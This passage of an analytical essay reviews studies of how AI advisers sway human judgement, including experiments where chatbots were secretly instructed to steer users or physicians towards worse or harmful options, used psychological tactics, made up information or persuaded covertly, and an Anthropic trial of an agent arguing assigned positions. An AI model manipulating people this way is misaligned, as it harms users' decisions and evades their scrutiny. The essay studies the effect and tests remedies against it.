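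Studies have found both reluctance to rely on algorithms and a preference for their advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

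People's trust in AI advice depends on the subject and on what they have seen the adviser do. In *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), 283 people rated whose advice they would prefer on ten topics, on a scale from 0 (an AI's) to 100 (a human's). The average was 63, and only technology and software, at 46, fell on the AI side of the midpoint. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), the share of ethical dilemmas on which people preferred the AI's advice rose from 27% to 47% once its quality was evident, and to 54% when they did not know the source. The Greenfields analysts had a technical problem and had watched the agent write working code, both of which favour trusting it.

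But people can think highly of advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups. If some chatbots encouraged larger gifts and others smaller ones, the effects could have cancelled out. Physicians can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own.

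The 72-point flip rate doesn't show that the analysts gave the agent's advice unusual weight, though it may look like a clear exception. A choice between two options has no midpoint, so a small change of mind can reverse it. Suppose analysts' views fall on a scale from 0, certainty that yield per unit of cost is the right measure, to 100, certainty that yield per hectare is, and each analyst picks the measure on their side of 50. The agent argues for yield per hectare as if it stood at 90. An analyst who starts at 45 and gives the advice a weight of 30% ends at 58.5 and switches, while one who starts at 20 and gives it the same weight ends at 41 and doesn't.

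If the agent argues for the other measure as if its own position were 10, the same weight moves everyone who starts below 67 to the cost side. Analysts who start between about 33 and 67 therefore choose whichever measure the agent favours. If 72% of them start in that range, the flip rate is 72 points, even though nobody gave the advice more than the ordinary weight. Many analysts could well have started there, because the researchers picked decisions on which both options were defensible.

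An analyst near the middle is also never far from the agent's position. According to *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of this research, one laboratory study found that people followed an expert AI adviser more readily when its recommendation was close to their own first judgement. An analyst who had no view before the agent spoke has no first estimate for the formula, so the weight on advice cannot be calculated.

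### Advisers that promoted the worse option

An experiment can show harm as well as influence when one option is clearly better. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. For the tracker, the other three were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a subscription that eventually exceeded it.

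Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. The researchers instructed one chatbot to serve the user and gave two others a hidden objective. These two would score 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and 0 for the best one. One of them also had a list of psychological tactics, including charm and guilt.

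The journal PNAS published the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a hidden objective made the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five to eight times as high. The share of people who preferred an inferior option rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones.

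The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reports this as people choosing badly "five to eight times more often", which is a much larger claim. Suppose 30% of people would prefer a bad option with a neutral adviser. Five times as many would be 150% of people, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds by five instead raises them from 3 to 7 to 15 to 7, or 68% of people, a rise of 38 points.

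Most participants still called the chatbots with hidden objectives helpful. In the financial decisions, 87% said this of the one without the list of tactics and 79% of the one with it, compared with 97.5% for the neutral chatbot. Without being asked, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the chatbot without the list and 29% in the one with it, while nobody did so for the neutral chatbot. The tactics seem to have made the chatbot easier to detect, and they did not reliably make it more effective.

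This fits the Greenfields trial, in which an agent had a large effect using only honest arguments. But it doesn't show that honest arguments would have worked as well on Sabour's participants, because both chatbots with hidden objectives were given the participants' personality traits and instructed to consider their vulnerabilities. The one with the list of tactics also sometimes made up information.

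Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes a larger financial experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome, but the share of people who chose it fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the other.

Even without that chatbot, more than a third had chosen the wrong fund, so many probably didn't know how to compare the two. The figures would fit if 28% knew the answer and 72% guessed, since half of the guessers would be right by luck (28 + 36 = 64). The chatbot would then have persuaded about nine in ten of the guessers and none of the others. Other splits are possible, but this one shows how an adviser can have a large effect without changing anyone's firm view.

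### Physicians given harmful advice

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026) is the closest parallel to Anthropic's trial. Barrit, Salvagno, Corriero and colleagues recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries to work through anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain and nerve injuries. This was the physicians' own field, so they had every reason to hold firm views. Each used the same AI model under two conditions without knowing it. The model was instructed to steer them towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were which.

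| | Steered towards correct options | Steered towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 (9%) | 190 (84%) |

Longer clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 made at least one harmful decision despite noticing something unusual. Only two physicians suspected that the model was systematically steering them.

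The physicians were working in their own specialty and had good reason to resist the model's advice, but they still made harmful decisions about half the time. This weakens two possible explanations for why the analysts gave way in Anthropic's trial, that they were new to farming and that they had no reason to resist because neither option was wrong. However, the physicians were judging written cases, with no patient in front of them and no colleagues or later test results to contradict the model.

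An earlier experiment found that experience did help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

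| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. In the mammogram study that The Transmitter describes, by contrast, a computer aid made the most skilled readers worse at finding difficult cancers. Both results come from only a few experts, so experience could still help moderately, though not in every task.

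The type of advice may also matter. Dratsch's radiologists saw only a category on a screen, while Barrit's physicians could raise doubts with a model and get a reply. If experience mainly helps people think of objections, it would protect them better against a label than against a model that can respond. That would explain the difference between the two studies, but nobody has compared the two kinds of advice on the same physicians.

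### Where expertise seemed to help

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, the think-aloud study by Ma and colleagues, provides the strongest case for expertise. Its 20 participants had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees were likely to leave a company. Participants were told in the brief that the dataset did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute for that information.

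Without direction, the agent did this in a circular way. For example, it might count everyone with few meetings as a leaver and then use the number of meetings to predict who would leave. Such a model scores 90% or more for accuracy because its input was also used to define the outcome. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on the participants' own ratings of their experience and skills. The experts scrutinised the agent's output more than the novices did, and they more often told it which method to use. When participants were asked afterwards how their own model worked, the experts earned 51% of the available points on average and the novices 22%. Two experts and no novices realised that their model was circular.

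The experts' scores varied widely around that average, and three of the eight scored zero. One of those three gave the job to several subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. The experts' submissions were also only slightly more valid than the novices' (59% against 50%), a gap that chance could explain in a group this small. Understanding the work also took time, and the participants who understood theirs best had completed 30% of what the task required, compared with 76% for the rest. Expertise clearly helped some people understand what the agent had done, but there is little evidence that it improved what they handed in.

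In Anthropic's trial, IT之家 reports, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's effect on judgement calls. This can be reconciled with the result from Ma and colleagues, who measured whether people understood their models. An analyst can fully understand difference-in-differences and still use it because the agent suggested it, so the experts in Ma and colleagues' study may also have accepted many of the agent's judgement calls.

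Their experts also had an error to find, since asking how the agent defined a leaver reveals that the model is circular. The Greenfields agent had a sound argument for preferring yield per hectare, which an analyst would have found by asking.

The participants in the think-aloud study also varied more in skill, from designers with almost no background in data science to data scientists with more than ten years' experience. Expertise could therefore make a much larger difference among them than among Anthropic's analysts, who had all passed the same test on causal inference.

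Knowledge of the subject may protect people better than knowledge of the method. Anthropic found in its economic research on Claude Code that experts in the subject of a task succeeded more often and recovered from errors more easily, while coding skill mattered less. The Greenfields analysts knew the method but not the subject. However, Barrit's physicians knew their subject very well, so this cannot be the whole explanation. A more likely one is that the agent in the think-aloud study made a mistake but did not try to persuade people of it, whereas Claude Code and the physicians' model were both instructed to persuade.

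### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion against one open conversation

Instructing an AI to persuade people doesn't always have much effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with most of the features of a commercial one and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

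The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a ratio of about ten to one. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.)

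Lack of opportunity explains some of this gap. Basic income came up in only about 3% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. They estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people the argument reached, which is twice the overall figure but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

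The remaining factor of five must come from something else. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared while the user was working on another task. Timing probably also contributed. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old by the time their effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was about 0.14 standard deviations. This suggests that the influence fades, although those people were not a random selection.

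The stealth group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, and were less willing to keep using it. People in the open conversation noticed the persuasion far more, rating their chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn rated theirs. Yet they changed their views ten times as much as the stealth group, so recognising an attempt at persuasion is evidently not enough to resist it.

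Claude Code in the Greenfields trial had more in common with the open conversation. The researchers concealed that they had assigned its position, but the agent stated that position plainly and argued for it on a question the analyst had to answer that same hour. It also had to raise all four choices of method, so it did not need the analyst to mention weighting first. The small effect of stealth persuasion is good evidence that an assistant would struggle to change people's politics while helping them plan a holiday, but it offers little reassurance to an organisation whose analysts ask an agent about methods all day.

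Hidden influence can work when it concerns what a person is already doing, as in the autocomplete experiment that Requarth describes. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) probably covers the same experiment. The slanted suggestions were at least as covert as the remarks about basic income, but they appeared inside the participants' own essays, on the subject they were writing about.

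### Why the effect on the analysts was so large

Some of the difference between these results comes from how researchers measure influence. The flip rate compares an agent that argues for an option with one that argues against it, so the 72 points are the sum of a rise and a fall from the share of analysts who would choose the option if the agent took no side. These two movements average 36 points. The experiments on index funds and basic income measured movement in only one direction and found 30 and 21 points. Sabour's 38 points fall between a one-way and a two-way measure, because the neutral chatbot's advice also helped people find the best option.

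The physicians' results include both directions, with differences of 47 points in harmful decisions and 58 in correct ones. The effect on the analysts is therefore the largest of the group, but not vastly larger than the others. Several differences in the experiments' conditions could explain the remaining gap.

| | Right answer | View beforehand | Expertise | Who did the work | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
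| Greenfields analysts | No | Stated first on 19% of decisions | In the method, not in farming | The agent wrote the code | An exercise |
| Barrit's physicians | Yes | Years of clinical training | In their own field | Physicians decided, with AI help | Anonymised cases |
| Sabour's participants | Yes | Rated every option first | None needed | Participants chose after a chat | Hypothetical |
| Ma's professionals | For some parts | Varied with skill | From novice to expert | Shared with the agent | An exercise |
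| Velez's voters, open conversation | No | The chatbot opposed their stated view | None needed | No work involved | A survey answer |

The lack of a right answer is probably the most important of these differences. A physician who follows harmful advice has to set aside some knowledge that contradicts it, whereas a Greenfields analyst had no such knowledge and may already have been close to the middle of the scale. But the lack of a right answer isn't enough by itself, because basic income has no right answer either and the open conversation moved the voters less, though they were defending a view they had already expressed.

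Few of the analysts already had a view, and the agent's lean had about a third less effect on the decisions where they did. A prior view may therefore offer some protection, though not much. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found something similar with an ordinary chatbot that had no side to promote. Across 30 kinds of decision and 1,500 participants, AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the chatbot tended to flatter them and offer reasons for what they already thought. Most of the experts Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite.

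Who does the work probably matters too, although none of these experiments isolates its effect. Sabour's participants only rated four options and the voters only answered a survey, but the analysts had to produce an analysis, and the agent was producing it for them. They could accept its suggestion on weighting by letting it carry on, but to reject it they had to interrupt the agent and explain what to do instead. One of the data scientists in the think-aloud study, who understood the task better than almost anybody, described a related problem: "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it." This person felt more involved in the agent's output than in their own original idea.

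Expertise does less to explain why the analysts followed their agent more than other people followed theirs. In both trials that gave professionals a persuasive adviser, many of them gave way to it, whether or not they knew the subject. Low stakes can't explain the difference, because hardly anybody in these experiments had much to lose.

Higher stakes might reduce all of these effects. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were given difficult questions they could skip. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped skipping questions. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants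 followed the AI less and admitted ignorance more often, though still far less often than people without the AI.

That remedy works only if somebody knows the right answer. Neither weighting was wrong, so the Greenfields board could not have offered a bonus for choosing the right one. But it could have rewarded analysts for reporting how much the estimate changed under the weighting they didn't choose.

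## Evidence from everyday use of AI

AI companies keep records of a great deal of real work, which has stakes that these experiments lack. Unlike a one-hour trial, the records show what people ask for when no researcher has set the task, how often they ask for it and how their habits change over months. They also cover far more people. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people.

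### Why a log rarely shows what a person would have decided alone

For the Claude Code study, Anthropic had a model read each transcript, list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Choosing a measure of productivity would count as planning, so people seem to make most decisions of this kind themselves, whereas the Greenfields analysts mostly followed their agent on them.

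But a transcript doesn't reliably show where a decision came from. Suppose an analyst types "use yield per hectare" after the agent has argued for it. A model reading the exchange could reasonably attribute the choice to the agent, which proposed it, or to the analyst, who gave the instruction. Neither attribution shows what the analyst would have typed if the agent had argued for yield per unit of cost.

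Counting how often users accept the agent's suggestions doesn't show how much the agent influenced them, because they might have chosen the same options anyway. In everyday use, users can also influence what the agent suggests. If a user complains about fuel prices in the first message, the agent will probably suggest yield per unit of cost, and accepting that suggestion partly reflects the user's own priorities. The coin flip ruled this out in the trial. A log is most informative when a person states a plan and then abandons it, but the analysts in the trial took a side before the agent did on only 19% of decisions.

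### Severe harm in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used such records to look for something more serious than ordinary influence. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values.

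In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. One model screened out conversations in which the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

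| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion (beliefs) | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A conversation counts as severe reality distortion if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. Severe action distortion means that a user hands Claude many decisions in different parts of their life.

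The ratings are rough. The model came within one level of the human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The rates also measure risk more than harm. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

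### Why these rates are compatible with 86%

The 86% agreement in the Greenfields trial is compatible with a rate of 1 in 6,000. Even if all fifty analysts had followed the agent on every choice, their conversations would almost never have counted as severe. The first model might have removed them as technical. For any that got through, the rating scheme puts help with technical tasks under "none" for action distortion. A strict rater might call the agent's one-sided case "biased information", but that counts only as moderate reality distortion.

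The definition of disempowerment supports the same conclusion. Sharma and colleagues state that neither deference nor a change in behaviour is disempowering in itself. An analyst who accepts yield per hectare has not formed a false belief about the farms and has probably not betrayed a deeply held value. The cooperative's members may care a great deal about the choice, but they are not part of the conversation.

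In the worst cases on Claude.ai, users typically asked what to do or whether they were in the right, and Claude told them. In the trial, by contrast, the agent volunteered its view on questions that many analysts had not raised.

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. This is good evidence that coding sessions rarely feed delusions, but the researchers were not trying to detect agents' influence on technical judgement calls, so it is poor evidence that such influence is small.

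Users' ratings would not reveal such influence either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but low ratings are to be expected there because regret was often one of those signs. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average.

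People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical users. Still, a company that looked for undue influence by checking bad ratings would miss the users who hadn't noticed it. Most of the people whom Sabour's chatbots steered towards worse options, for example, still called them helpful.

### Agents that wait and output that nobody can read

Employees at Anthropic deal with far more agent output than the Greenfields analysts, who had one agent, one question and about an hour. In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own workforce. They combined employment and usage records with surveys, calendars and 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the humans worked.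 Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. This figure may exaggerate the pressure on staff, since an agent can also be waiting while its user eats lunch. Hochstein (2026) adds in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether the business needs its agents to be busy.

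The time needed to read the agents' output is more informative. Hochstein reports the study's estimates of how long, at 250 words a minute, an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

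Nobody needs to read all of an agent's output, just as a manager doesn't need to read every draft. But a choice of weighting may take up one line in thousands, so someone who reads a tenth of the output depends on the agent to point out the lines that matter. One engineer complained that agents are bad at this, comparing them to children who report an unopened juice box with the same alarm as a bleeding finger.

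### Would scarce attention increase deference?

None of these studies measured whether busier people defer more, but it seems likely. Even with a single agent, the Greenfields analysts typed neither a view nor a question about alternatives on 39% of decisions, and people supervising five agents would presumably do the same on more. Analysts who took a side first were also somewhat less influenced, and busier people have less time to form a view.

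Experts may be especially exposed because, although they are best able to question a choice of method, they also have the most to read for each instruction they give. In the Claude Code study, each instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output for novices, and about 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts.

On the other hand, the analyst who planned for 40 minutes gave the task plenty of attention and still adopted the agent's changes. People also can't be persuaded by an argument they have no time to read. If they had less attention to spare, they might be persuaded less often but overlook more of the agent's choices, and the total influence might not change much.

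Some people may respond to scarce attention by making decisions earlier. At Anthropic, the share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein's examples of this work include writing specifications for jobs that several agents carry out. A person who names the outcome measure in a specification has chosen it before any agent offers an opinion. If scarce attention does increase deference, the effect is probably largest on decisions that nobody thought to specify.

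Anthropic is also an extreme case because it sells the agent, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to work fast and use Claude for everything. Its hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and autonomy over technical expertise, but people can make only limited use of good judgement if they never see the decisions that call for it.

### What scientists say they want to keep

In November 2026, Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. It reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists about the work they would give to an agent. Many were happy to hand over large-scale data processing, coding, documentation of procedures and repetitive administration. They wanted to be able to check the methods and sources behind a result, and to know who was responsible for it.

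Some also wanted to protect their own expertise. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another researcher doubted whether a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing.

Tasks these scientists would delegate can contain decisions they would want to keep. For example, a scientist who delegated the processing of the Greenfields data but kept the interpretation could lose control of the weighting without noticing.

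Several of the scientists checked AI answers against the original publications, but checking for errors may not reveal the agent's choice of method, because a defensible choice is not an error. Checking whether the agent followed the requested method works better, but only if the scientist had requested one.

The evidence doesn't show that experts give away the important decisions they say they will keep, because the 17 scientists and the fifty analysts are different people. Ai2 also found its interviewees through a network it had built in earlier surveys, so they may have thought about these questions more than most.

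Anthropic's interviews with creative professionals come closer to a direct comparison, because the same people described both the control they wanted and the decisions they had left to AI. But the interviews rely on self-reports, and many people hide their use of AI. Herdagdelen and colleagues could have made the comparison properly by asking the analysts, before they started, which decisions they intended to make themselves.

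### A field study that would close the gap

No study of real work has randomized the agent's suggestions. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes the closest experiment. Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, gave Claude Code to a randomly chosen 400 of them, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

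That experiment randomised access to the agent, not its advice, so comparing the two groups' methods would reveal little about the agent's influence. Among those given Claude Code, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group, so access led only about 7 people in 100 to use AI for this purpose. If the agent's default moved those people's choices by 36 points, as much as an assigned lean did in the Greenfields trial, the whole group's choices would shift by about 2.5 points. With 400 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of three or four points.

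Randomising the suggestion would be far more efficient. Researchers who already use a coding agent could agree to have its suggestions sometimes randomised over several months. When a decision with two defensible options came up, the agent would randomly suggest one, suggest the other, or ask the user to choose without suggesting either. The third group would show what people choose without a suggestion, which the Greenfields trial could not show. The agent would otherwise behave normally, without instructions to argue for its suggestion, so the result would apply to everyday use.

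Asking for consent would affect the result, because people who know that a suggestion may be random might trust it less, and the study would then underestimate the agent's normal influence. The researchers could limit this by waiting until the work was nearly finished to reveal which decisions were involved. But they should reveal them before anyone publishes, and supply the results under the other option, since real readers and clients would rely on the analysis.

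Such a study is feasible. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two suggestions would take about 800 decisions, or somewhat more if each person's decisions tend to be similar. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted coding agents. If each faced five suitable decisions, there would be 1,250 in total, about 830 of them with a suggestion.

Researchers could run an easier but weaker test with existing records. If a new version of a model happens to use a different weighting by default, they could check whether users' analyses change after its release. Other things would change at the same time, including the tasks people bring to the model, but nobody would have to experiment on a client's report.

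## Tests of ways to keep human judgement independent

Herdagdelen and colleagues end their abstract by calling for ways to measure deferral and to help experts recognise it. KIberblick lists their practical proposals. An agent could point out each decision during the work, give the best argument for every option, or ask for the analyst's view before stating its own preference. Analysts could also state their own assumptions. The trial tested none of these ideas, because all fifty analysts had an agent that argued for one side. Other researchers have tried similar remedies, though mostly on questions with a right answer.

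### Deciding before the agent speaks

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an early test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to swap to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, along with an explanation or a note on how certain it was. Others had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these hurdles than with explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the hurdles that worked best, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

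Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues tested the same idea on experts in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays, and some had to record a provisional answer before they saw the AI's. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

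This indiscriminate resistance reduces accuracy when the AI is usually right. It does less harm on a choice such as weighting, where neither answer is wrong. An analyst who chose the weighting first would also still have the agent's help with the code.

The trial suggests that deciding first would give only modest protection, since analysts who had already taken a side often gave it up when the agent objected. The flip rate was 53 points where analysts took a side first. If requiring everyone to choose first lowered the rate on all decisions to that level, agreement with the agent would fall from 86% to about 76%, still far above chance.

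The true effect of such a rule could be smaller or larger, because nobody randomly assigned analysts to take a side. Someone who picks a measure only because a form requires it has little reason to defend it. But some of the views analysts volunteered may have been passing remarks in a chat, and a written choice with a reason might be harder to give up.

A new trial could keep the random leans and also randomly require half the analysts to choose before the agent spoke. If its estimates were as precise as those in the Greenfields trial, fifty analysts in each half would be enough to detect a drop of about 25 points in the flip rate, but the trial could easily miss a smaller drop.

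Asking analysts to decide before they hear from the agent creates a record of their initial preferences, even if it doesn't protect their judgement from the agent's influence. A team could then compare how often its analysts change their minds when the agent disagrees with them and when it agrees. In the trial those rates were 60% and 6%. The gap between them is a rough measure of deference that can be calculated without knowing the right answer.

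### Hearing the other side

People can also resist a suggestion by looking for reasons against it, which psychologists call considering the opposite. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked 60 car mechanics and dealers to value a used car. The experimenter mentioned a low price to some and a high price to others, and asked half of each group for reasons against that price. The suggested price had considerably less influence on the experts who were asked for reasons. Answering took them very little time, and they were judging something they knew well.

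An analyst has to know of an alternative before arguing for it. A trained analyst could probably list the drawbacks of difference-in-differences unaided, but someone new to farming might not think of yield per unit of cost. KIberblick therefore advises people to ask the agent for the best argument against its own recommendation. Turner suggests making this a standing request in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents read when they start work on a project. The agent would point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

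In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues tested whether adding an opposing adviser helps people answer hard questions about a text they have not read. In one version, a single human adviser who had read the text argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. In the other, two advisers argued for opposing answers. The judges were right 74% of the time with one adviser and 84% with two, and the debates were about a third shorter than the one-sided conversations.

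The single adviser closely resembles the Greenfields agent, except that the judges knew their adviser might be defending the wrong answer, while the analysts did not know that someone had assigned the agent its side. Hearing both sides could therefore help the analysts more than it helped the judges.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues found a similar benefit with AI advisers in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4–10% more accurately after hearing two AIs argue than after talking to one.

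Both studies measured accuracy, which doesn't apply to a choice between two defensible measures. On judgement calls, an agent that argues both sides would succeed if analysts' choices depended on their own priorities instead of the agent's. The agent in Anthropic's trial had firm preferences even without an assigned lean, so it might still write a longer and stronger case for the option it preferred. Researchers could check for this by asking readers who don't know the agent's preference to compare the two cases.

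### Warning people about influence

Warnings are easy to give, but the evidence for them is discouraging. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues report two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). One appears to be the autocomplete experiment that Requarth describes. The researchers told some participants, either before or after the writing task, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes.

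Labelling arguments as AI-written has also failed to make them less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policy. Some participants read that an AI had written the argument, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everybody who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

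This is reasonable behaviour if the argument is good. A general warning also leaves people with nothing specific to do. An analyst who reads "AI may influence your judgement" doesn't know that the weighting is a choice, or what the estimate would be under the other option. A specific note, such as "The agent used equal weights, and weighting by production would raise the estimate by two points", gives the analyst something to act on.

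### Running every combination

An agent that writes code quickly can supply that information for every judgement call at once. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible options for each choice of method, run the combinations and report all the results. The four choices at Greenfields would give sixteen estimates. The figures below are invented, but they show what the Greenfields board might have received instead of a single number.

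| Outcome and comparison method | Enrolled farms, weighted by production | Enrolled farms, equal weights | All farms, weighted by production | All farms, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield per hectare, comparison of levels | 6.8% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Yield per hectare, difference-in-differences | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Yield per unit of cost, comparison of levels | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
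| Yield per unit of cost, difference-in-differences | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Six of the estimates in the table are above the board's range of 3–4%, six are below it and four are inside it, so the recommendation clearly depends on judgement calls. Changing the weighting moves an estimate by only 0.4 points and never takes it into or out of the board's range, so it matters little if the agent makes that choice. Changing the outcome moves an estimate by three points. No estimate based on yield per hectare is below the range, and none based on yield per unit of cost is above it.

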